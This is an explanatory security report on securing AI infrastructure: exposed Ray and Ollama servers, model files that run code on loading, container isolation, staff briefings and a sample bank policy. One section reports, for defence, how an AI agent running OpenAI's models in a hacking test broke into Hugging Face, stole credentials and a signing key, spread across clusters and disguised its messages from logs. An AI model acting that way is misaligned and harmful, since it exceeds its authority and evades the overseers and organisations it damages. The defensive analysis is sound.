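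The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* still marks the reported Ray vulnerability as disputed. It includes the developers' position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network.

Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), writing for the security firm Oligo in *ShadowRay 2.0*, take the opposing view. They accept that Ray is safe on a trusted network, but observe that many users put it on the internet anyway. Anyscale did not regard the missing login as a flaw, so there was no fixed version to install, and organisations that relied on updates remained exposed. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) argues more broadly that Ollama's maintainers are responsible for making its defaults safe, because most of its users are developers and hobbyists who will never configure a proxy.

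Anyscale's argument about extra power holds only if the operator meant to admit everyone who can reach the cluster. That is roughly true on a controlled network, but an open network also admits strangers, whom a login would have distinguished from real users. Anyscale was right that a login cannot replace network controls, as the weaknesses of Ray's shared tokens show. But in the attacks that followed, strangers only had to submit jobs, and even a shared token would have stopped those who did not have it.

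Anyscale conceded in 2023 that a login could be useful as an additional layer of security, and promised to add one. Ray 2.52 included it almost two years later. Saglam announced it on 21 November 2025, three days after Oligo published its account of the second wave of attacks. The announcement called the feature "opt-out", but operators had to switch it on. The later change to make it the default largely settles the practical dispute in the critics' favour, although Ray's developers still tell operators to use a controlled network as well.

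### Attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Oligo traced the first known attacks exploiting Ray's lack of a login to late 2023 and disclosed them in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. The attackers had compromised thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole secrets and data.

In early November 2025, Oligo found a new campaign by a group calling itself IronErn440, which may have been active since September 2024. The attackers submitted jobs to open clusters, then used Ray's scheduler to run their program on every machine in each cluster. They also used compromised clusters to attack others. GitLab removed their account on 5 November, but they moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub took down their repository, they created another. OWASP (2026), a software security association, hosted a talk in June 2026 whose abstract described the campaign as still active and growing.

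The attackers were especially interested in clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which Lumelsky and Elbaz say cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. At that rate, renting eight for 30 days would cost about $17,000 to $23,000 (8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 GPU-hours). In one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use while a hidden program was mining, so operators should compare the dashboard with their cloud bills or the hardware's own measurements.

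Ray's dashboard also helped the attackers correct their commands, because it kept the error messages from failed jobs where they could read them. Read-only access to logs therefore needs a login too.

### How many servers are exposed

Researchers have published very different totals for exposed AI servers:

| Researchers | What they counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Ollama hosts seen at least once | 293 days, to early 2026 | About 175,000 |
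| LeakIX | Ollama servers without a login | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| Rapid7 | Open Ollama servers | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |
| Mysterium VPN | Exposed AI endpoints | September 2026 | 36,769 |
| Oligo | Ray servers listed by a search engine | November 2025 | Over 230,000 |

The first three rows do not show a fall in the number of open Ollama servers. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted every host seen over most of a year. Many appeared only briefly, and about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. A long study can also count a home computer more than once if its internet address changes. Rapid7's scan covered a single day, so a server that was switched off or had moved would not add to its total.

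Counts of servers without authentication also depend on the method of detection. Cisco described a study that first used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find servers on the default ports of popular programs. It then sent each server a request to see whether it required credentials. A count based only on the first step would include servers with a working login. It might also include unrelated software, since ordinary web servers often use port 8000, vLLM's default. Both steps miss servers on unusual ports.

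Oligo's figure for Ray comes from Shodan and includes some honeypots, fake servers that researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo also describes the growth inconsistently, as a tenfold increase in one place and as a rise from a few thousand to over 230,000 in another. The figure suggests that exposure is widespread, but it is not a count of vulnerable clusters.

Repeated scans by the same organisation are better evidence of a trend. Underhill (2026) reports in *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* that this rise took place over nine months. The rise means that more tools were reachable from the internet, but some may have required a login.

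Mysterium VPN, a privacy company, found an HTTP authentication gate on only 2% of the endpoints it examined, or about 700 (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). This check could miss applications that display their own login page, so the share with some kind of protection may be higher.

Rapid7 looked for signs that strangers had already used the servers. Ollama lets anyone who can reach an open server add models, which then appear in its list. Rapid7 read these lists and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). KIberblick gives the types of evidence:

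| Evidence in the model list | Servers |
|---|---|
| Markers that strangers had apparently left, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare internet address | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or disposable registries | 1,721 |
| Names of commercial models such as GPT-4o, probably small models under false names | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as password files | 55 |

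A server can appear in several rows. The markers show that someone could give the server commands, but not that they did any damage. The file paths show what some attackers wanted, but we can't tell from them whether the attackers got it. Rapid7 could also have missed intrusions, because an attacker can delete an entry from the list. Over half is still a high share for a method that detects only intrusions that left traces.

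Attackers also search for such servers systematically. GreyNoise, a company that runs honeypots, recorded about 80,000 requests checking which models endpoints offered. Some contained simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, presumably to identify the model from its answer.

### What authentication leaves open

Stolen credentials let an attacker get past a login. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for access to language models, and victims left with fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Gateways that forward requests to several model providers are attractive targets because they hold each provider's keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks in which intruders exploited LiteLLM, a popular gateway, and stole credentials.

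Software can also spread credentials further than operators expect. When vLLM runs across several machines with Ray, it may copy nearly all the main process's environment variables to every worker, including cloud keys and Hugging Face tokens. vLLM's developers regard all machines in the cluster as equally trusted. Operators who don't trust every machine equally can list the variables to exclude in `ray_non_carry_over_env_vars.json`, or keep credentials out of the environment.

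**Bugs in the login** can let an attacker in without a credential, as happened with MLflow's job endpoints. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) reported that callers could use vLLM's protected endpoints without the key. The flaw affected versions from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0, and was found in a source code audit, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026). Operators who had set a key and tested it with an ordinary anonymous request would have missed the flaw, because the server would have refused that request as expected. A firewall that admitted only the bank's own systems would still have blocked outsiders.

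Authorised users can cause harm by mistake, like the data scientist in JFrog's scenario who loads a malicious model. Requests from the attacker's code then look like hers to the registry. Narrow permissions reduce the damage, but authentication does not check whether a model is safe.

People who share a server may also learn about one another's requests. vLLM saves the work it does on recent prompts so that it can respond faster to new ones that begin the same way. A user can send a guess and measure how quickly the answer starts. A fast start suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. vLLM's guide cites research in which this signal, for beginnings of only eight tokens (words or parts of words), scored 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the bank lets several departments use the disputes model, it can give each one a secret random value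 to send with its requests as `cache_salt`. vLLM then reuses saved work only between requests with the same value, which makes some answers slower.

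## Isolating the workloads that must still run untrusted code

A login controls who can submit code, but an authorized user may still submit code from an untrusted source. The bank's admission team loads outside pickle files to convert them, and data scientists occasionally test models that need the remote code flag. It is safest to assume that any such file is hostile, so the bank should run it where it can reach as little as possible.

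### What a container shares with its host

A container gives a program its own files, process list and network connections, and the operator can limit its memory and processor time. But all containers on a host share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, storage and hardware. Programs in containers make system calls directly to that kernel.

A flaw in the kernel can therefore let code escape from its container, although a filter on system calls can prevent this by blocking the calls the flaw depends on. JFrog thus slightly overstates the risk when it says that every Linux flaw that lets an ordinary program take full control of a machine is also a container escape. Docker's default filter blocked the usual route to JFrog's example, CVE-2022-0185, whereas Kubernetes normally applies no filter unless the operator asks for one. Operators can also make escape possible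 by starting a container in privileged mode, which removes most of the restrictions, or by giving it access to the host's files.

Sandboxed containers, such as those that run under Google's gVisor, put a substitute kernel between the program and the host's kernel. The substitute handles most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host, so an attacker can reach fewer flaws in the host's kernel. Kata Containers and Amazon's Firecracker go further by running each workload in a small virtual machine with its own complete kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machine, to escape.

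| Boundary | Main cost | Suitable work at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Very little | Code that the bank wrote or reviewed |
| Sandboxed container | Slower file and network access, and some programs fail | Data scientists' experiments |
| Small virtual machine | Memory for each extra kernel, and a slower start | Converting strangers' pickle files |
| Separate physical machine | A whole machine | Untrusted code that needs a GPU for a long time |

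How much a sandbox slows a job depends largely on how many system calls the job makes. A model that spends its time multiplying matrices makes few and loses little speed, but a job that reads millions of small image files may become much slower. Small virtual machines can be hard to use because the bank's servers may themselves be rented virtual machines, and some cloud machine types do not allow another virtual machine inside them. Start-up time is rarely a problem, since Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in a fraction of a second.

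### Why GPUs make isolation harder

To use a GPU, a container needs direct access to the device and its driver. Much of the driver runs inside the host's kernel and takes long, complicated commands from the program in the container. A bug in the driver may therefore let the program escape the container in a way that the usual filters don't cover. gVisor supports some NVIDIA GPUs by passing these commands on to the host's driver, so the program can still reach the driver's bugs.

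A virtual machine can have a whole GPU to itself and run the driver internally, so an attacker who exploits the driver controls only that machine's kernel. No other workload can use the GPU in the meantime. Some NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can be divided into as many as seven parts with separate memory, which leaves less of the GPU idle but takes more setup.

The software that connects containers to GPUs has had flaws too. In 2025, NVIDIA fixed one in its Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) that let a malicious container image run code on the host with full privileges. This flaw matters most to companies that rent out GPUs and run their customers' images. The bank was less exposed because it builds its own images and the only things it takes from outside are models, but it still needed the update.

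The bank can often avoid the problem because converting a model rarely needs a GPU. The admission team can convert the cheque-reading model on an ordinary processor in a small virtual machine. It can then test the converted version's speed on a GPU without running any of the publisher's code.

### One container per model or one for all

JFrog compared how two open-source serving platforms, KServe and Seldon Core, limited what a malicious model could do. On both, the researchers could easily run code inside the serving container by uploading a model that executed code on loading, but the platforms differed greatly in what they could do from there.

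KServe loaded each model in its own pod, a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together. From inside one pod, the researchers could not reach other models or datasets, and they concluded that an attacker would need something like a kernel flaw to get any further. Seldon Core loaded all the models in one container. Without escaping that container, a malicious model could alter the others so that they gave answers of the attacker's choosing, or send copies of them to an outside server.

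These results apply to the versions JFrog tested for its August 2024 study, and current installations may behave differently. Seldon Core 2 has a multi-model mode in which many models share an inference server, and KServe has had a similar option called ModelMesh. Operators should therefore check their own systems. Models are not isolated from one another if they share a model folder inside one serving container or if the same server process runs them.

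By this test, the bank's Triton server resembles Seldon Core. It runs the fraud model and the credit-limit model together, so malicious code in one could change the other's scores. Sharing a server saves memory and lets several models use one GPU. It is reasonable when every model is in a data-only format and has passed the bank's checks. A model that can run code should have its own container, with no access to the other models' files.

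Separate containers offer less protection when one large model runs across several vLLM workers, because a hijacked worker could attack the others through the pickle messages they exchange. The bank should isolate the whole group from other models and rebuild every worker in it if one is compromised.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an intruder used malicious datasets to enter Hugging Face's production systems, then gained administrator rights over several Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines managed together). According to the security company Elastic, OpenAI stated on 21 July that the intruder was an AI agent system running OpenAI's models in an internal test of their hacking ability.

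Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, while the company was still assessing the damage. A detailed timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. The two accounts and later analyses give this sequence:

1. **Reading files.** The configuration of a malicious dataset told a processing worker to read files on its own machine. The worker's loader checked web addresses against an approved list but did not check local paths. It returned the worker's source code and its environment variables, which contained passwords and tokens.
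2. **Running code.** Another configuration contained a Jinja template that ran Python on the worker.
3. **Taking the node's identity.** The intruder's code obtained cloud credentials belonging to the node, the machine that hosted the worker's container.
4. **Controlling nodes.** Using the node's identity, the intruder requested tokens for a storage driver that had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. It created a privileged pod with access to the host's files, took full control of the node and spread to eleven nodes.
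5. **Reading the cluster's secrets.** One stored object held 136 keys. They included a key to the company's private network and a credential with administrator rights on more than one cluster. The intruder also found the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, and began making valid tokens of its own.
6. **Moving further.** The intruder added 181 nodes to the private network and gained write access to some internal source code.

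The first disclosure described both flaws in the dataset loader as ways to run code. The timeline's summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), shows that one of them only returned the contents of files. This matters for defence because removing dataset scripts, as Hugging Face had already done in its public library, does not help when a data file can make the loader read files it should not.

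Once its code was running, the intruder rarely needed another software flaw. trackr.live's step-by-step analysis, *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), shows that the intruder relied almost entirely on valid credentials and existing permissions. Trinh and Nguyen had described the route from a node's credentials to control of a cluster three years earlier, in *Privilege escalation in AWS Elastic Kubernetes Service* (2023). Running the worker in a small virtual machine would not have stopped this attack by itself, because the worker could still have requested the node's credentials over the network.

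The intruder opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest that they held tasks and solutions from hacking tests. It also read records of searches on the dataset service. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (user applications hosted on the site), and verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The intruder used its write access to propose a code change aimed at the automated build system, but a policy limiting what that system may execute prevented any harmful change from taking effect.

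Hugging Face found no bulk extraction in the logs it examined, but as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out, this does not prove that nothing left its systems. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation published in September and based on public evidence, reports that the agents also searched the company's Slack messages. That would not contradict Hugging Face's statement about customer content, but it would mean that the intruder saw more internal material than the early accounts suggested.

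Hugging Face closed both routes through the dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes and replaced the affected credentials. It tightened the rules on which pods its clusters accept, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. It also blocked pods from using the metadata service, the source of the node's credentials, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. As a precaution, it advised users to replace their access tokens.

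### Controls for each stage of the attack

If the workers had held no lasting credentials, the file-reading flaw used in the intrusion would have exposed their source code but no passwords, and the code that ran next could not have taken the node's identity.

Clearing the environment variables is only part of this, because cloud machines also hand out credentials on request. On Amazon's cloud, the metadata service gives them to programs on the machine, and containers can often reach it by default. The node needs those privileges to join the cluster and assign network addresses, but AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking* says that pods should not usually inherit them. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* recommends two settings together:

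- `HttpTokens` set to `required`, so that a program must first obtain a session token from the service.
- `HttpPutResponseHopLimit` set to `1`, so that the reply carrying this token can't travel the extra network step into a container.

The session token alone is not enough, because a program in a container can request one too. A container that uses the host's network avoids the extra step, so untrusted workloads should not have host networking. A network policy that blocks the service's address adds further protection.

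Some workers do need a credential, for instance to save their results. Tailscale, whose software ran Hugging Face's private network, suggests issuing credentials that expire quickly, or sending requests through a proxy that adds the credential so that the worker never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, but the idea doesn't depend on its product. Short lifetimes alone would have helped less in this case. The intruder created its privileged pod at 19:53 on 11 July and became an administrator on other clusters at 22:43, well within the 24-hour lifetime of the storage driver's tokens. Even with one-hour tokens, it could have kept requesting new ones for as long as it controlled a node.

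A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen token, because the thief can make new tokens until every service stops trusting the key. Cloud key services can sign a token without releasing the key. But trackr.live warns that an attacker who controls a program with permission to request signatures can get any token signed. A separate service should therefore check what each token would allow before requesting a signature for it.

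**Restricting outgoing traffic** would have made it harder for the intruder to download tools and take control of the worker from outside. noze reports that the intruder communicated through ordinary public sites, including text-sharing services and more than a hundred single-use addresses on a service that records web requests. Allowing connections only to the few addresses a worker needs would have blocked these sites, whereas a blocklist of known malicious sites would have missed them.

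But the list would have had to include Hugging Face's own service, which the intruder also used to send results out and to store messages in public datasets. The worker should therefore be able to read the dataset it is processing and write only to one results folder. Swarm traces reports that the agents also used domain name lookups to smuggle data out, so those need restricting too.

Denying workers access to cluster administration would have limited the stages of the intrusion from the storage driver's tokens onwards. Kubernetes gives each pod a token for its control interface by default, but most workers don't need one. Removing it would not have been enough here, because the intruder used the node's identity. The operator should also block the network route from workers to that interface and set an admission policy, which checks each new pod against rules and can refuse pods that are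 privileged or use the host's files. A permissions audit could have found two mistakes, the storage driver's right to create pods everywhere and the shared credential with administrator rights.

Keeping the workers in a separate cluster, with no important secrets and no shared credentials, would have left the intruder much less to find. Encrypting the stored secrets on disk would have made no difference, because Kubernetes decrypts them for anyone with permission to read them, and the intruder had that permission by then.

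**Disposable workers** start fresh for each file and disappear when the job ends. Each needs a clean image that the job cannot alter. They would have shortened the intruder's stay on the worker and removed any tools it left there. They also protect one customer's data from code in the next customer's file. They would have done little once the intruder controlled a node, because it ran self-restarting copies of its program on eleven nodes. Deleting pods would not have removed the intruder, so Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines.

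**Alerts on unusual reads** could have stopped the intruder sooner, while it was exploring its permissions and collecting secrets. Elastic, which sells detection software, lists warning signs such as a worker starting a command shell, rapid reading of many secrets, and a node's identity appearing from a new place. For tokens, a better rule is to alert when a node requests one for a program it is not running. Alerting on every token request would not work, trackr.live explains, because a busy cluster renews tokens constantly. Detecting the mismatched requests requires the audit log, which is off by default on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

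Alerts are useful only if they reach someone in time. Hugging Face's monitoring had linked some of the suspicious activity but did not rate it as urgent or call the staff on duty. The intruder was busiest on a Saturday, when it took 7,677 of its roughly 17,600 recorded actions. The logs also did not reliably show what the intruder had stolen. According to noze, a simple search of them recovered only a quarter of the secrets because the intruder had disguised its messages. This is another reason to replace every credential that the compromised machines could reach, not just those that appear in the logs.

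### A worker for converting outside models

The bank can apply most of these controls in the settings for the worker that converts the cheque model. On a Kubernetes cluster that already supports small virtual machines, the main part might look like this:

```
metadata:
  labels: {job: convert}
spec:
  runtimeClassName: small-vm
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  restartPolicy: Never
  activeDeadlineSeconds: 3600
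  containers:
  - name: convert
    image: registry.bank.example/convert@sha256:<digest>
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
      seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
    resources:
      limits: {cpu: "4", memory: 16Gi}
```

The name after `runtimeClassName` is the one the bank's administrators gave their virtual machine option. The next line withholds the token for the control interface, and the two after that stop the job from restarting and end it after an hour. The `securityContext` settings remove privileges that a conversion doesn't need and turn on the system call filter. The team also gives the worker a read-only copy of the publisher's files and an empty folder for the results.

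A network policy for pods labeled `job: convert` can block all their traffic by listing no permitted connections. Kubernetes stores the policy even if the cluster's network software does not enforce it, so the team has to test it. Before the worker handles a real file, an engineer runs a harmless job with the same settings. The job tries to contact the metadata service, the Kubernetes control interface and an outside website, and to look up a domain name. All four attempts should fail, and the engineer should repeat them after each change to the cluster. Datadog's free Managed Kubernetes Auditing Toolkit can automate the metadata test on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

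## Briefing users and setting organisational rules

The isolated worker protects the bank only if staff send outside models to it. A data scientist in a hurry can still load one on her own laptop, which holds her registry password. She is less likely to do this if she understands the danger and has a quick, approved way to get the model she needs.

### What a briefing should teach

A briefing could open with the statement in Apache Spark's *Spark ML Model Security* that loading a model is "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code". According to the document, the same applies to scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow. Spark is an open-source system for processing data across many machines, so a malicious model may run on several of them at once. The statement is too broad for a safetensors file, which holds only data, but it is the right assumption for anyone who doesn't yet know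 what a repository contains or which program will read it.

The rest of the briefing can be short:

- **Loading can run code before the model makes any prediction.** Someone who loads a model "just to have a look" may already have run an attacker's program. Downloading a file doesn't run it, so users can read the description and the list of files first. JFrog notes a popular belief that only pickle models can do this, but several other formats can too.
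- **Popularity is not proof of safety.** Download counts include automated systems, and attackers can copy a well-known name. Hugging Face's "verified" badge confirms an organisation's identity, but doesn't mean that anyone has audited its models.
- **A clean scan is not proof either.** The researchers behind *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* uploaded two malicious files in the skops format to Hugging Face, with the company's permission. None of the site's scanners supported the format, and the site labelled both files "Safe". PickleScan flagged a malicious pickle file when its name ended in `.pkl`, but reported "not a pickle" when the researchers renamed it to end in `.skops`.
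- **A safe file extension covers one file, not the whole repository.** *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) looked at repositories whose owners had accepted an automatic conversion to safetensors. In 98.7% of them, the old PyTorch file was still there.
- **A request for the remote code flag is a request to run a program.** Users should look for `trust_remote_code=True` in any example they copy. Hugging Face shows warnings about the flag elsewhere on its site, but not beside the example code in model descriptions.

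Staff at the bank should take models from the internal registry and ask the admission team for any that are missing. If a model behaves oddly after loading, they should report it at once, even if they are not sure anything is wrong.

### What practitioners believe about safe settings

The work that produced the skops test also included a survey, which 62 people completed. The results cover only the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. The researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without telling them that the survey was about security. Participants saw four short scripts that loaded a shared model, rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10, and explained any discomfort.

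| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Participants had some reason to feel more comfortable, because both settings stop simple attacks. But the same researchers had found several ways around Keras's safe mode, and Google's security team told them, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Of the eight people who still worried with safe mode on, four were cybersecurity specialists. Among the 44 participants from other fields, only four (9%) mentioned code execution.

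Setting `weights_only=False` in PyTorch lets a pickle file run any code its author likes, yet 25 of the 53 participants did not list this as a concern. The name may be part of the reason, since it sounds like a choice about how much of the model to load. A briefing should explain what each setting does, because users can't work it out from the names.

Hubs that scan uploads, such as Hugging Face, have a similar effect on confidence. In the survey, 39 participants (73.6%) said that using one would make them more comfortable. The survey was small and its participants were not a random sample, so these percentages are rough. It also measured how people said they felt, which may differ from how they act at work.

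*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* analyses over 600 public discussions from GitHub, Stack Overflow and the forums of Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub, and finds more specific misunderstandings. Many users thought that the remote code flag only let the library read a model's metadata. Others confused it with pinning a revision and believed that doing one made the other unnecessary. Some assumed that the flag worked the same way in every library. People usually post when something has gone wrong, so the discussions are a better guide to which mistakes a briefing should address than to how common those mistakes are.

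Knowing about the danger may not be enough to change what people do. By August 2024, Hugging Face's conversion tool had offered safetensors versions to the owners of 35,094 repositories, and 83.5% of the offers were still open. Some owners had probably abandoned their projects or never seen the offer. In the few cases where there was real discussion, the main worry was that the converted model might not work properly, and some developers reported crashes or worse results. One supporter of safetensors recommended it mainly because it loads faster. The bank may therefore persuade more people by giving them a tested conversion than by repeating the warning about pickle.

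### How developers load flagged models

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI had publicly flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models in 5,040 repositories.

The researchers then examined Python files, excluding tests, to see how the code loaded the models. They identified 533 places where a program loaded a flagged file in a way that could trigger the reported deserialization problem:

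- In 272 places, the program used a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, such as Transformers' `pipeline`.
- In the other 261, a safeguard existed, but the developer had left it out or switched it off.

Developers switched on the remote code flag in 48 places. They often wrote a check before loading a model, but only for practical matters such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included checking a hash or signature.

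The figure of 533 overstates the danger. Nguyen and colleagues counted a call to `torch.load` as unsafe if the developer had not set `weights_only`, but PyTorch 2.6 and later enable that protection by default. Protect AI's list probably also includes harmless models, since the listed model that appears most often in the code is a test model from Hugging Face itself. Still, many of these developers never chose a security setting, so the people who set the library's defaults effectively chose for them.

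### Evidence on security training

None of these studies tested whether briefing people makes them load models more safely, and there may be no published trial of this. The best indirect evidence comes from training against phishing, in which attackers use deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a randomised trial with over 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. For eight months in 2023, the organisation sent its staff simulated phishing emails. Employees who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

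Trained employees clicked on 1.7 percentage points fewer of the emails than the control group did. The effect was statistically significant but much smaller than the differences between emails. In the control group, 1.6% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, compared with 31% for one about holiday policy. The researchers also found no clear link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how often they clicked.

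Low engagement probably explains part of this result. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of a later click than those who received one but didn't finish it. This difference may reflect the kind of person who finishes such exercises, although people who finished a page of plain text showed no similar benefit.

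Training can also backfire. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, found that the phishing training it tested was ineffective and could have harmful side effects. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), which included interviews with 25 employees, identified such training as a possible source of misunderstanding and overconfidence. Data scientists taught to check for safetensors could similarly become overconfident and stop looking at the other files in the repository.

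The comparison with model loading is loose. An employee has to spot a deceptive email among dozens of real ones, often within seconds, whereas a data scientist chooses models deliberately and less often, and can follow a simple rule about where to get them. This suggests that a briefing on models could work better. But a malicious model may work perfectly and give the user nothing suspicious to notice. The trial also took place at a single healthcare organisation, where most staff were not programmers.

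The bank could run its own small trial by briefing a randomly chosen half of its data science teams first, then comparing how often each half adds `trust_remote_code=True` or `weights_only=False` to new code. Without a control group, the bank might credit the briefing with an improvement that came from a software update. With only a few teams, the result could easily be inconclusive.

### Safe defaults and the people who decide on exceptions

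A safe default, such as PyTorch's weights-only loading, protects people who never attend a briefing, forget it or are in a hurry. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that, against phishing, an organisation with limited resources will probably get more from technical measures, such as physical security keys for logging in, than from training.

The usual objection to relying on safe defaults is that someone must still decide whether to override them when they block a file. These decisions will keep arising because some popular new models still use pickle, as Qin and colleagues found. Between 2% and 4% of models on Hugging Face and two smaller hubs, or roughly 45,000 repositories, need custom code. Strict rules also encourage workarounds. In the public discussions about the remote code flag, developers described copying repositories, editing model files and patching the library to avoid its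 restrictions.

Each argument is right for a different group of people. Most of the bank's data scientists need only the approved route and a short explanation of why it exists. The few people who approve exceptions must be able to read a model's code, understand what each setting permits and recognise when a sandbox is necessary. This group is small enough that the bank can afford practical exercises with an instructor. The bank should spend first on defaults, because it can check the settings on every machine but not whether everyone remembers a briefing.

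### Official guidance and binding rules

In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) presents it as best practice for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. The agencies' advice includes inspecting imported models in a separate environment before use, running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, and controlling access to the models' interfaces.

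Newer joint guidance covers the whole supply chain. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, is dated 6 March and discusses the risks in data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. The NSA has issued the guidance too. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, buyers should use it to decide what to ask and require of vendors. On the subjects that matter most here, the bank could ask:

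- **Formats:** Can the product refuse models that run code on loading, and does it do so by default?
- **Access:** Which endpoints does the login not cover?
- **Unused functions:** Which features are on after installation, and how can an operator turn each one off?

Guidance from standards bodies is also voluntary in most cases. NIST, the US standards institute, advises developers in SP 800-218A to verify the origin and integrity of an existing model before using it. EN 304 223, a baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires organisations to include AI in their security training, and developers to manage the risks of functions that a model doesn't need. The standard uses the word "shall", but its requirements bind only organisations that claim to follow it or have agreed to in a contract.

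Binding rules depend on the country and the industry. If the bank operates in the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires it to limit staff access to what their work needs and to include security awareness in compulsory training. The law does not mention model formats, so the bank has to set its own rule for them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to manufacturers, will require most digital products sold in the EU to have secure default settings from December 2027. This should eventually leave buyers with fewer settings to correct.

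### A sample policy

The bank's policy can fit on one page. The head of the machine learning platform owns it and reviews it every six months.

1. Staff load models and datasets only from the bank's internal stores. The admission team decides what enters them from outside.
2. The registry accepts safetensors and ONNX files. Every other format needs an exception.
3. Nobody may use `trust_remote_code=True`, `weights_only=False` or `safe_mode=False` without an exception. The build system rejects code that contains these settings.
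4. Every shared service has a named owner, requires a login and runs only the features that its owner has listed as necessary.
5. Anyone who may have loaded a suspect model reports it immediately. The bank does not punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly.

To request an exception, a staff member names the model and its full commit hash, explains why no approved model will do, and lists the data and systems the work needs. A security engineer from another team reads the code and answers within two working days. This deadline matters because people who wait weeks for an answer are more likely to look for a way around the rule.

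An exception covers one version of one model. It expires after 90 days, when the permissions end automatically, and renewing it requires a new review. For the model that sorts customers' messages about disputed payments, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | `publisher/disputes`, with the full commit hash |
| Permission | Remote code flag, for this commit only |
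| Reason | Transformers does not yet support this kind of model |
| Where it may run | An isolated machine with no stored passwords and no network access |
| Data it may use | Invented messages, not real customers' |
| Owner | Head of the disputes team |
| Reviewer | A named security engineer |
| Approved and expires | 1 December 2026 and 1 March 2027 |

The owner is responsible for ending the exception early if Transformers adds support for the model or someone reports a problem with it. If nobody is willing to be the owner, the bank should refuse the request.

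### What to do after loading a suspect model

Speed matters because an attacker's code can copy passwords within seconds and use them from another machine. The person who loaded the model should do the following:

1. Disconnect the machine from the network, but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold evidence. If it is a cloud machine, ask the security team to isolate it.
2. Don't load the model again to see what happens, and don't delete it.
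3. Call the security team from another device. Say which model it was, when and where it ran, and which accounts were logged in.

The security team then takes over:

1. Revoke and replace every credential that the machine could reach, working from a clean computer. Start with those for the model registry, the source code and the cloud accounts.
2. Stop inference servers and pipelines from loading anything that the machine or its user has added to the registry since the model ran. Check the signatures of the older models too.
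3. Search for the file's checksum across the bank, isolate any other machine that loaded it and block the file in the registry.
4. Save the evidence, then rebuild the machine from a clean image.
5. Tell the person who reported it what the investigation found, even if the model was harmless.

The last step encourages people to report the next suspect model. *Phishing in Organizations* found that employees' reports detected phishing effectively and created little extra work, which is some evidence that encouraging reports is worthwhile. A suspect model may attract fewer reports than a mass email because fewer people will have loaded it, so the bank should not discourage someone who may be the only person to notice a problem.
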